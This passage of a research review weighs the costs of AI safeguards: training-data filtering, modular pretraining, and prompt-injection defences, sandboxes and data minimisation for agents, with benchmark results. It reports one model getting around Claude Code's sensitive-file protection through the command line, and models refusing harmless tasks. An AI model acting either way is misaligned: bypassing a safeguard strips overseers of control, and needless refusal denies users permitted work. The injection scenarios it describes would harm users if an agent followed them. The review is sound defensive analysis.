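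The best evidence that removing dangerous training data has a negligible effect on performance outside the forget domain comes from protein models. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

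They measured loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.02 nats means that a model typically gives the correct amino acid about 2% less probability. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats, and an equivalence test ruled out a change as large as 0.02. On viral proteins, the strictest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.16 nats, or about 15% less probability. Filtering also left the ability to rank mutations in non-viral proteins practically unchanged.

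Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the test covers variation between proteins but not between training runs. Their forget domain, viral proteins, was also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the data. A database records which proteins come from viruses, and the models apparently learn little from viral proteins that helps with other proteins. Medicine and biology share sentences, methods and vocabulary, so a text filter can't separate them as cleanly.

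### Losses inside the forget domain

Many people do legitimate work in the fields that filtering targets. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of retained knowledge because these subjects overlap with the dangerous knowledge they wanted to remove. That makes sense for judging whether a filter removes what it is meant to, but a result of "no degradation" then doesn't show whether the model has become less useful to a virologist developing a vaccine.

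The boundary between what a filter should remove and what it should keep can be fairly arbitrary. Rathi and Radford counted neurology, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. If their filter gave a midwife worse answers about pregnancy, that would count as unintended harm, while worse answers about neurology for a neurologist would count as success.

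Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had another model judge whether the answers were relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer (the paper gives a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another), and relevant and coherent answers three to four times rarer.

One question was how adults usually get botulism, the illness caused by the toxin that the pharmacist's patient received as a medicine. The unfiltered model correctly answered that the usual cause is food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The model with masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model with token removal described it as a kind of cell growth. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both of the latter models treated "cold" as a temperature.

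An answer that blames botulism on social media is unlikely to mislead anyone. The model with document filtering retained more medical information, but its answers were more misleading. It blamed botulism on food poisoning from *Salmonella* and other germs, and recommended avoiding raw meat and eggs. It also described diabetic retinopathy, a common eye disease, as a rare failure of the pancreas. These answers are fluent and sound medical, so a worried patient could easily believe them. A weaker filter that leaves fragments of a subject in a model may therefore harm some users more than a stronger filter that removes the subject entirely.

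A developer can reduce this danger by training the filtered model to refuse questions in the forget domain, so that users at least know to look elsewhere. Rathi and Radford tried this with the health questions. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so the filtering also made the model less useful to people with no interest in medicine.

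Filtered models also had trouble telling one field of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. This would make it hard to teach a model to answer a neurologist's questions while refusing questions about dangerous infections.

The protein models' losses were uneven across viruses. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well each model ranked mutations by their measured effects, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. The unfiltered model had been most accurate on retroviruses, so its score there had the furthest to fall. Most of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids was also in human viruses that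 the researchers did not class as pathogens of concern. Filtering would therefore deprive an HIV researcher of a useful tool but take almost nothing from someone who wanted to misuse influenza.

A narrower filter could spare some of these users. In the model with 650 million parameters, removing only the viruses that infect humans (0.11% of all sequences) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.10 nats. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of sequences) raised it by 0.16 nats. The damage from narrow filters stayed mostly within the families they removed. If the developer filtered only human viruses, the model would therefore remain mostly useful to a researcher who studies plant viruses or the viruses of bacteria.

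Commercial developers have published much less about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The Chinese company Moonshot has since reported that removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

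The hacking test measures protection but not the effect on defensive work. A security engineer who finds a flaw in the company's software may need to know whether an attacker could exploit it before deciding how urgently to repair it. Judging that takes some of the same knowledge as an attack. The share of hacking tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so some loss on defensive tasks is plausible. Measuring that loss would require a paired test on jobs such as finding flaws, judging their severity and writing repairs.

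### Getting the knowledge back

Users may be able to supply some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. Their filtered models did well when given the summary. Similarly, a pharmacist could paste the manufacturer's information about botulinum toxin into a filtered model. This helps people who already know which document they need, but not those who turned to the model because they didn't know where to look.

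Pasting a document into the prompt also helps attackers who have the right one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts how a model processes a forbidden subject. Models given both treatments resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. With this extra protection, pasting in the document would no longer work for the pharmacist.

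Anyone who can download a model can also train it on the missing material. For the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities with less than $80 of computing. An attacker could afford that, as could a laboratory with the right sequences and a competent programmer. Biologists who use the model as released are the most likely to be left with the restricted version. In the model with 650 million parameters, the retraining also slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which was a larger increase than the filter had caused.

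Users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so they depend on the developer to offer a version that includes the removed knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered dataset produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted to offer a model with virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and one without it to everyone else would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

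Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both versions from one training run. Their method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small group of extra neurons in each layer of the model. When the model trains on general text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The developer's labels on the training text determine which module learns. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can delete or switch off.

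The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. They then trained a larger model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each module can be on or off, so the four modules give 16 versions of the model. Switching off a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering the training data would have, without making the model worse in general. Restoring the missing knowledge with a little further training was also about as hard as it would have been after filtering. These results held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

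GRAM may also reduce the harm from labelling mistakes. If a document filter wrongly flags a paper on antibiotics, no version of the model will learn from it. With GRAM, the paper's contents would go into a module. Users with that module could still benefit from them, but others could not. GRAM therefore helps virologists only if the developer switches on the virology module for them. In practice, this probably means verified access, where a provider loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

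Anthropic lists several limits of GRAM. Nobody has tried it on the largest models or in training a commercial product, and Anthropic is not sure it will ever use the method in its own products. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which is an uncertain guide to how well they would help with real work. The most serious limit, which applies equally to filtering, is that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For example, knowledge of why one molecule is more stable than another can't easily be confined to a weapons module, and a model without that knowledge would be worse at chemistry.

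### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter can remove any subject its owner chooses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who improve safety methods are also unintentionally building tools for censorship. They point to reports that Chinese AI companies begin by removing politically "problematic" information from their training data. Filtering is more thorough than most forms of censorship because a model can't reveal what it never learned. If a company only trains a model to refuse questions about a massacre, a user may still get an answer by rephrasing the question.

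The effects can also spread to models whose developers did not intend to censor anything. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the text available in that language, which Chinese government controls have heavily shaped.

One reply is that governments don't need these methods, since they can ban a model they dislike. Another is that courts and laws in democracies limit such abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries have no such laws, and that legal protection depends on governments being willing and able to enforce it. They don't want researchers to stop working on these methods, because models without safeguards would also hurt people. They acknowledge that filtering is the hardest of the methods to misuse, since it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing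 power.

Safety research could help states censor more precisely. This is more worrying than its lists of forbidden words, which add little to the ones censoring states have long had. If a filter could remove one subject and leave everything else intact, the model would score normally on general tests whether the missing subject was nerve agents or a political massacre. The better a filter preserves the model's performance for harmless users asking about other subjects, the harder it is for them to notice what is missing.

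Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and researchers to build standard tests for suppressed information. Publishing everything a safety filter removed would help attackers by putting the dangerous material in one place. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the deleted documents for safety reasons. An auditor could examine such documents privately, check that they include papers on pathogens and no political history, and count how many of the deleted papers a doctor would have wanted the model to read.

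## What does isolating an agent or limiting its tools cost?

Isolation and tool limits restrict what an agent can do rather than what it knows, so an agent can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail because it can't open a file, reach a website or send a message. These restrictions are much easier to test than filters on training data, because an evaluator can run the same model with and without them.

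Most published tests cover defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it works for the attacker instead of the user. The users have done nothing wrong, and nearly everything their agents read is harmless. How much a defence hinders them depends on how much of that harmless material it treats as hostile.

### What a sandbox and an allowlist take away

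Besides restricting files and network access, a sandbox can keep credentials, such as passwords and signing keys, out of the agent's reach. The agent may still be able to do tasks that require them. For example, when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate program holds the user's login for Git, the system programmers use to share code. That program checks each of the agent's requests before passing it on, so the agent can still upload its work.

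Two users who both "use a sandbox" may have very different restrictions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs in a terminal, while its file tools and any connected services still run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. With either option, an agent that has any network access can still leak what it can read.

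A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may use and switches off the rest. An agent that summarises emails might be allowed to read them but not send them. This follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which also proposed "psychological acceptability", the principle that security should not make a system much harder to use. To illustrate what happens when security ignores usability, Zhang and colleagues quote Robert Morris's rules for a secure computer, which are not to own one, switch it on or use it.

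Fixed limits on an agent still hold when an attacker has fooled the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic argues that safety depends on such limits and not only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. However, fixed limits also block legitimate tasks that need an exception.

### Separating the plan from the data

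CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and others published in 2025, goes further than an allowlist by controlling the order in which an agent uses its tools and the data it gives them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a Python program that carries out the task.
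2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program asks for, such as a date or an amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Instructions hidden in an email can therefore mislead the quarantined model, but they can't add a step to the program. Likewise, when one agent in a team asks another for information, the answer arrives as untrusted data and can't change what the first agent does next.

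### How a legitimate task fails

Suppose the hospital pharmacist asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice stored in a file. The agent can plan this before opening anything, since it only has to read the file and send the money. All the defences described so far can allow that.

Now suppose the invoice contains an extra line: the supplier has corrected the amount, and the customer should log in to the supplier's website to download the new version. The line is genuine. An unrestricted agent would probably fetch the new invoice and pay the right amount. A restricted agent can fail in several ways:

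- A detector that scans tool results for instructions flags the line and discards the whole file. The agent loses the supplier's name and account number along with the suspicious sentence.
- A tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any data, has allowed only the file reader and the payment tool. The agent reads the line but can't open the website.
- With CaMeL, the quarantined model can read the line but has no tools, and the privileged model wrote the program without seeing it. The program pays the old amount or stops.

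The defences guard against lines like this because a criminal could write almost the same thing to send the agent to a fake website. The detector classifies the line by its wording, while the other two defences block the extra step no matter who asked for it.

A task can also fail when the agent has planned every step correctly. In one task from the AgentDojo test set, the agent has to invite Dora to a workplace chat using the email address on her website. The program can list the steps in advance (read the website, find the address, send the invitation), but the address comes from an untrusted page, so a strict policy may refuse to send anything to it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of dependence on untrusted data as one reason CaMeL blocks legitimate tool calls.

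Isolation also doesn't prevent every attack. If the user wants a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains a hidden instruction to choose that hotel, the attack only requires the quarantined model to return that hotel.

### AgentDojo: 97 harmless tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the test set that most later studies use. Its 97 harmless tasks cover four simulated settings: office email, calendars and files (40 tasks), workplace chat (21), travel bookings (20) and banking (16). Code checks each result, for example whether the right payment went through, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement. The researchers combined these tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases.

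Besides benign utility, AgentDojo gives two scores for the attack cases. Utility under attack is the share of these cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the tasks without any defence. Adding a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked like an attack cut this to 41.5%, a drop of about two-fifths. Debenedetti and colleagues blame the detector's many false positives.

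Other defences did not make the agent less useful on this test. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised benign utility to 85.5%, presumably because it kept the agent focused on the task. The tool filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56.3% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 50.0% without a defence. The filter suits AgentDojo because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it would fail when the tools needed for a task can't be identified in advance. It also offers no protection when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the attack cases.

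### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent has to change its plan. It reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user. On real websites, most third-party instructions are helpful, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first.

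Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as those in AgentDojo. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Harmless tasks completed (of 60) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
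| None | | 32 | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 38 | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detector | 36 | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 18 | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 6 | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | Chooses tools in advance | 5 | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 4 | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 0 | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | Separates plan from data | 0 | 0% |

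The defences that stopped most attacks also stopped most legitimate work. This partly explains their low attack success rates, since an agent that can do very little is also of little use to an attacker. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent's permissions became less accurate over long tasks with many tools, until it blocked almost every tool the agent still needed. DRIFT kept the most benign utility among the defences that stopped nearly all attacks, but still lost 14 of the 32 tasks. Some of the researchers who made the test had also built DRIFT and PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it too hard for those two defences.

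However, these results are close to a worst case. Li and colleagues chose the tasks because they expose a weakness in defences that rely on early planning. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. In a hospital, the pharmacist could approve the extra login and let the payment go through, though this would take some time and attention.

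GPT-4o is an old model, but Li and colleagues found the defences still unfit for practical use with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls CaMeL's cost on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to fall as models get better at planning and writing code. A better planner could, for example, include steps for handling a corrected invoice if one turns up. But it can't prepare for everything an unread document might contain, so better planning may reduce the cost without removing it.

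### Recent results side by side

He et al. tested seven defences on AgentDojo in November 2026, along with their own method, PIPETTE. PIPETTE trains the model on many different attacks so that it learns to ignore planted instructions while still using the information around them. It does not isolate the agent or hide anything from it. The table gives the number of harmless tasks that two small open models completed when there was no attack. The last two columns are for Qwen3-4B, and the times are for the office tasks.

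| Defence | Qwen3-4B (of 97) | Llama-8B (of 97) | Average attack success rate | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 39 | 33.3% | 4.4 |
| Spotlighting | 56 | 33 | 29.1% | 4.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 59 | 35 | 17.1% | 5.2 |
| PromptGuard | 62 | 31 | 10.3% | 5.1 |
| PIGuard | 62 | 34 | 3.3% | 5.6 |
| DataSentinel | 56 | 33 | 23.4% | 43.8 |
| MELON | 53 | 32 | 3.9% | 8.9 |
| CaMeL | 56 | 40 | 1.7% | not reported |
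| PIPETTE | 63 | 40 | 0.5% | 4.6 |

With CaMeL, one model completed four fewer of the 97 tasks and the other completed one more, differences that could easily be due to chance. The results for PIGuard show how much the choice of tasks matters. With this detector, Qwen3-4B completed two more AgentDojo tasks than without it, while GPT-4o completed 6 AgentDyn tasks instead of 32. The models differ, but so does the material they read, and a detector that can't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones does little damage in a test that has few helpful instructions.

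PIPETTE has the best or joint best result in every column except time, where it is second to having no defence. He and colleagues were comparing their own method with other people's defences, so an independent repetition would be valuable. PIPETTE also completed only three more tasks than one undefended model and one more than the other. Their claim that it avoids the usual drop in completed tasks is more convincing on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which completed 91 tasks without a defence and 90 with PIPETTE. The same model completed 82 after SecOPD, another method that trains the model to resist attacks. Meta SecAlign, a third such method, reduced Llama-8B's total from 39 to 29, so training can reduce the number of completed tasks more than isolation does.

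Training a model to resist attacks makes them less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, so there may still be reason to isolate it. When He and colleagues let an automated attacker make about 250 attempts at each of 40 cases, PIPETTE's failure rate ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the model and the type of attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* favours CaMeL because its protection comes from the system's structure and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. A hospital might reasonably give up more utility for that kind of protection when an agent handles payments than when it handles calendar appointments.

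That loss depends heavily on how often the agent has to replan. As a rough example, suppose CaMeL lowers an agent's score by 4 percentage points on tasks it can plan in advance, as it did for Qwen3-4B, and by 53 points on tasks it can't, as it did for GPT-4o. If one task in five requires replanning, the overall loss is about 14 points (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 53). If half do, the loss is about 29 points. Neither test set measures how common tasks that require replanning are in real work, so a developer would have to find out from its own users.

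Benign utility also doesn't measure how well an agent serves innocent users during an attack. With PromptGuard, Qwen3-4B completed 64% of tasks when there was no attack but only 26% on average during one, compared with 44% with no defence. The detector discards the whole tool result, including the information the user needs. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could exploit this by planting suspicious text where many agents will read it.

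The defenses also slow the agent down, as the table shows. DataSentinel made the office tasks take ten times as long, and MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, doubled the time. MELON also used 40% to 58% more tokens across the four settings. He et al. left CaMeL out of this comparison because it can rewrite its plan after an error and call the quarantined model any number of times, which makes its computing use hard to compare.

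### Warning labels on messages between agents

A milder alternative to isolation is to let a message through with a warning. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested a label with instructions to treat a message from another agent as untrusted, not to follow instructions in it and not to reveal secrets. In attack tests, the share of attacks that the models went along with was 56 to 61 percentage points lower with the label. But Han ran the tests with and without the label on different days, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

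To measure how much the label hinders harmless requests, Han sent two of them with and without it. One was to summarise a file and save the summary, and the other was to register a simple calculator as a new tool. Han used three models in two agent programs, openclaw and Claude Code, and ran each combination 20 times, for 480 runs.

In openclaw, every run succeeded with or without the label. The summary task took 12 to 19 seconds longer on average with the label, but the typical time between the first and last calls to the model increased by only 1 to 3 seconds. Much of the delay may therefore have had nothing to do with the label. The results in Claude Code were very different:

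| Model in Claude Code | Summaries completed, without and with label (of 20) | Registrations completed, without and with label (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 → 20 | 19 → 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 → 15 | 20 → 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |

The same total loss could have different causes. GLM-5.3 refused to register the calculator in all 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually tried, but stopped when Claude Code's protection for sensitive files blocked it. The same protection blocked MiniMax M3 in several runs, but the model got around it by using the command line. Its perfect score counts as no loss to the user, but a security engineer would probably not welcome the workaround.

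Han concludes that evaluators should report the cost of a label separately from the cost of other safeguards it triggers. That seems right, although the labels in the two programs differed slightly. Both described the sender as a remote agent, but the agent was named "user" in openclaw and "remote-agent" in Claude Code. The word "user" may have made the message seem more trustworthy, which could explain part of the difference between the programs' results.

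Refusing the calculator may not have been a mistake. Han's attack also began with a request to register a tool, and an agent that can't inspect the tool has little basis for telling the two requests apart. But for an organisation that relies on agents to set up tools for each other, a drop from 20 successes to none would make the system useless for that job.

None of these experiments cuts agents off from each other to prevent collusion. Han's comes closest because it restricts how one agent responds to another, but the first agent still receives the other's messages.

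### When isolation saves effort

So far the baseline has been an agent that can act freely. But many people use agents that stop to ask for permission, and a sandbox can make work easier than that. By default, Claude Code asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic says the drawbacks of this include lost productivity and "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. With a sandbox, the user sets the boundaries once, and the agent asks only before crossing them.

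Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandboxing option that reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal tests. That figure measures interruptions, not finished tasks, so it doesn't show how often the sandbox prevented legitimate work.

The permission prompts that disappear probably gave little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command disguised as a routine request, and they caught it 13.6% of the time, falling to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

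Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that decides whether each action is safe. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. If that result holds in ordinary use, auto mode protects users better than asking them does, while interrupting them less.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Its fast first stage wrongly flags about 8.5% of real traffic, according to Claude Almanac, a guide to the software. A second stage reviews the flagged actions, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the whole system's false positive rate at 0.4%. At these rates, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions in a day would have about two wrongly denied, instead of more than 40 with the first stage alone. The system also misses 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions.

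After a false denial, the agent can still look for another way to do the task. If it keeps being blocked, the user eventually gets a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which also warns of a small increase in tokens, cost and delay. A completion rate would not measure any of these effects if the agent still finished the task.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). This is weak evidence that auto mode makes people more productive, because customers chose whether to adopt it, and those who did may already have been the heaviest users of agents. A pull request may also be small or never accepted. A randomised rollout that compared teams' accepted work would provide stronger evidence.

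Sandboxes also require upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. For example, if a hospital starts using a new drug database, its agents can't consult it until an administrator adds the address to the allowlist. Claude Code also has a setting that turns off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable security that is too burdensome. An evaluator who studies only the users who keep a sandbox on will therefore miss the users it burdened most.

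## What does limiting context or adding noise to tool results cost?

An agent that can use all its tools may still do poor work if a safeguard withholds some of the results or adds noise to them. For example, the pharmacist's agent might open the patient's record but see only the entries that a filter classifies as relevant to botulinum toxin. If the filter drops an antibiotic prescribed for an unrelated infection, the agent can't warn that some antibiotics strengthen the toxin's effect on the muscles.

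Developers restrict context to protect private records, to remove instructions planted by attackers, or to keep a model from going wrong in a long conversation. In each case, a person or an automated system has to decide which information the model can do without, often before anyone knows what the task will require.

### A cap on conversation length

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot lost everything said so far. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early users, very long sessions could confuse the model. Search Engine Journal reported that Bing could become repetitive and unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions.

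According to the notice, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor measure of the cap's effect on users. If questions and replies each count as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the figure leaves out every conversation of 6 to 24 turns, all of which the five-turn cap would have cut short. Some of those users may have been better off starting again, but the trouble reportedly began at 15 questions, far above the cap.

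Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a counter so that users could see how close they were to it. By June 2023 the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. This suggests that the first cap was stricter than necessary, although Microsoft may also have improved the model in the meantime. More recent research mostly restricts which facts an agent receives rather than the length of the conversation.

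### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Data minimisation means giving a system only the information its task requires. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built an early version for agents that deal with outside parties, such as a restaurant or a clinic. It works like this:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table.
2. A first model, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's profile and picks out the suitable fields. It receives nothing from the outside party, so the outside party can't manipulate it.
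3. A second model talks to the outside party with only those fields available.
4. If the outside party needs something else, the agent can ask the user to release it.

The researchers tested this on invented user profiles without the last step. Utility is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions on which it revealed nothing. With Google's Gemini Ultra and an honest outside party, minimisation lowered utility from 98.9% to 88.7% and raised privacy from 94.4% to 97.2%, which is a poor trade-off. When the outside party made up a reason to demand private data, such as an alien invasion, minimisation raised privacy from 45.2% to 96.7% with a similar loss of utility. OpenAI's GPT-4 lost less than one percentage point of utility with an honest outside party, so the loss depends a good deal on the model.

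These scores are for single questions, but most tasks involve several. If a booking needs five correct answers and errors are independent, Gemini Ultra would complete about 95% of bookings with the full profile and 55% with the minimised one. Errors probably cluster, which would narrow the gap. But the test was fairly easy, because the agent chose its answers from a list. When it had to write its own answers to a larger set of questions, utility fell from 92.9% to 79.0%.

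*AgentDAM* (2025) measured completed tasks instead, using 246 tasks on copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a code-sharing site. Filtering the user's data beforehand gave unsatisfactory results, so the researchers relied mainly on instructions telling the agent to use only the data it needed. With these instructions, GPT-4o avoided leaks in 91.5% of tasks, up from 63.8%, but completed only 41.5%, down from 45.5%, or about 10 fewer tasks. Most of the losses came from agents refusing harmless tasks, such as commenting on a post. Anthropic's Claude had a similar drop in completed tasks, from 35.0% to 30.9%, but it had leaked little to begin with, so its share of tasks without leaks rose only from 90.2% to 93.5%. A developer who applies the same restriction to every model may therefore leave some users with fewer completed tasks and very little added protection.

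### When the missing field turns out to matter

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a form asks for information missing from the summary they were given. The four tasks were applying for a job, returning a purchase, booking a trip and filling in a medical form. Each agent's summary contained either everything it needed or everything except one field. Agents could also open more sensitive files, and the website encouraged them to volunteer extra details. The table gives averages over several models in three agent programs.

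| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Completed with no unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% |
| Summary with one field missing | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| Field missing, plus advice to avoid sensitive files | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Field missing, plus explicit limits on access | 29.8% | 23.3% |

Leaving out one field lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points and also made leaks more common, because agents searched for the answer in files the user had not authorised. In the job application, three models invented an email address in every run. This protected the applicant's privacy, but an employer would have had no way to reply.

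The further drop in the last two rows is partly due to the scoring, which counted an agent as failing if it obeyed the limits and left a required field blank, even though the user might have wanted that. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Cheong and colleagues give the starting point for this comparison as 52.8% in one place and 41.1% in another. They report no result for a missing field on ordinary websites, but when the summaries were complete, agents on those websites finished 83.3% of tasks without any unauthorised disclosure.

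A restriction can do less damage if it is applied later. Cheong and colleagues tried a second model that checks the form just before the agent submits it and clears any optional field whose content didn't come from the user's summary. This removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures. It couldn't lower the completion rate because it never touched required fields, but the tasks that had failed because of the missing field still failed.

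The same problem arises when a safeguard minimises what an agent sends to its tools. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near a cancer hospital. The weather service needs only the city, so their program replaces the hospital's name and address with "New York, NY". They tested it on 307 tool calls from three models, and every rewritten call was still valid in form. But when they ran 20 tasks to the end with simulated tools, only 16 produced an equivalent result. All four failures were map requests from which the program had deleted the address. Checking only whether the calls were valid would have missed these failures.

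### Hiding a value instead of deleting it

An agent sometimes needs to know that a piece of information exists without knowing what it is. For example, to click on the right box, it may need to know that a page has a password field, but not the password. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to make data minimisation less strict. Its program runs on the user's own device and scores every element on the screen for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is for the task. It deletes unnecessary elements, replaces sensitive but necessary ones with placeholders, and passes on the rest.

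Yu and colleagues measured the trade-off between usefulness and leakage by varying how necessary a screen element had to be for the program to keep it. At the setting they chose, the program kept 94.9% of the elements that mattered for the task and leaked 10.1% as much irrelevant sensitive information as sending the whole screen would have. Much stricter settings quickly removed elements the agent needed. Deleting sensitive elements instead of replacing them with placeholders lowered the share of elements kept that mattered for the task to 90.5%, but barely reduced leakage, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

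However, nobody ran an agent on the filtered screens, so the study doesn't show how many tasks would have failed. It also counts a placeholder as a preserved element, which is reasonable for a password box but not for a medicine's dose, where the task depends on the hidden value. The program kept all the elements that mattered for tasks such as adding an item to a basket, but only 91.6% of them for tasks that consisted of finding information, which is most of what the pharmacist does.

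Data minimisation may degrade answers less as models improve. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that more capable models need fewer of the personal details in a prompt. A better model can infer more from the remaining details, but not facts such as an address or a blood test result.

### Cleaning tool results

A safeguard can also edit what a tool returns. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two filters, which they call firewalls, against planted instructions. The Minimizer edits the agent's request to a tool, removing private data the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer, a language model, rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction. Both filters receive the user's request, unlike the reranker in Bhowmik's memory study, which never received the question.

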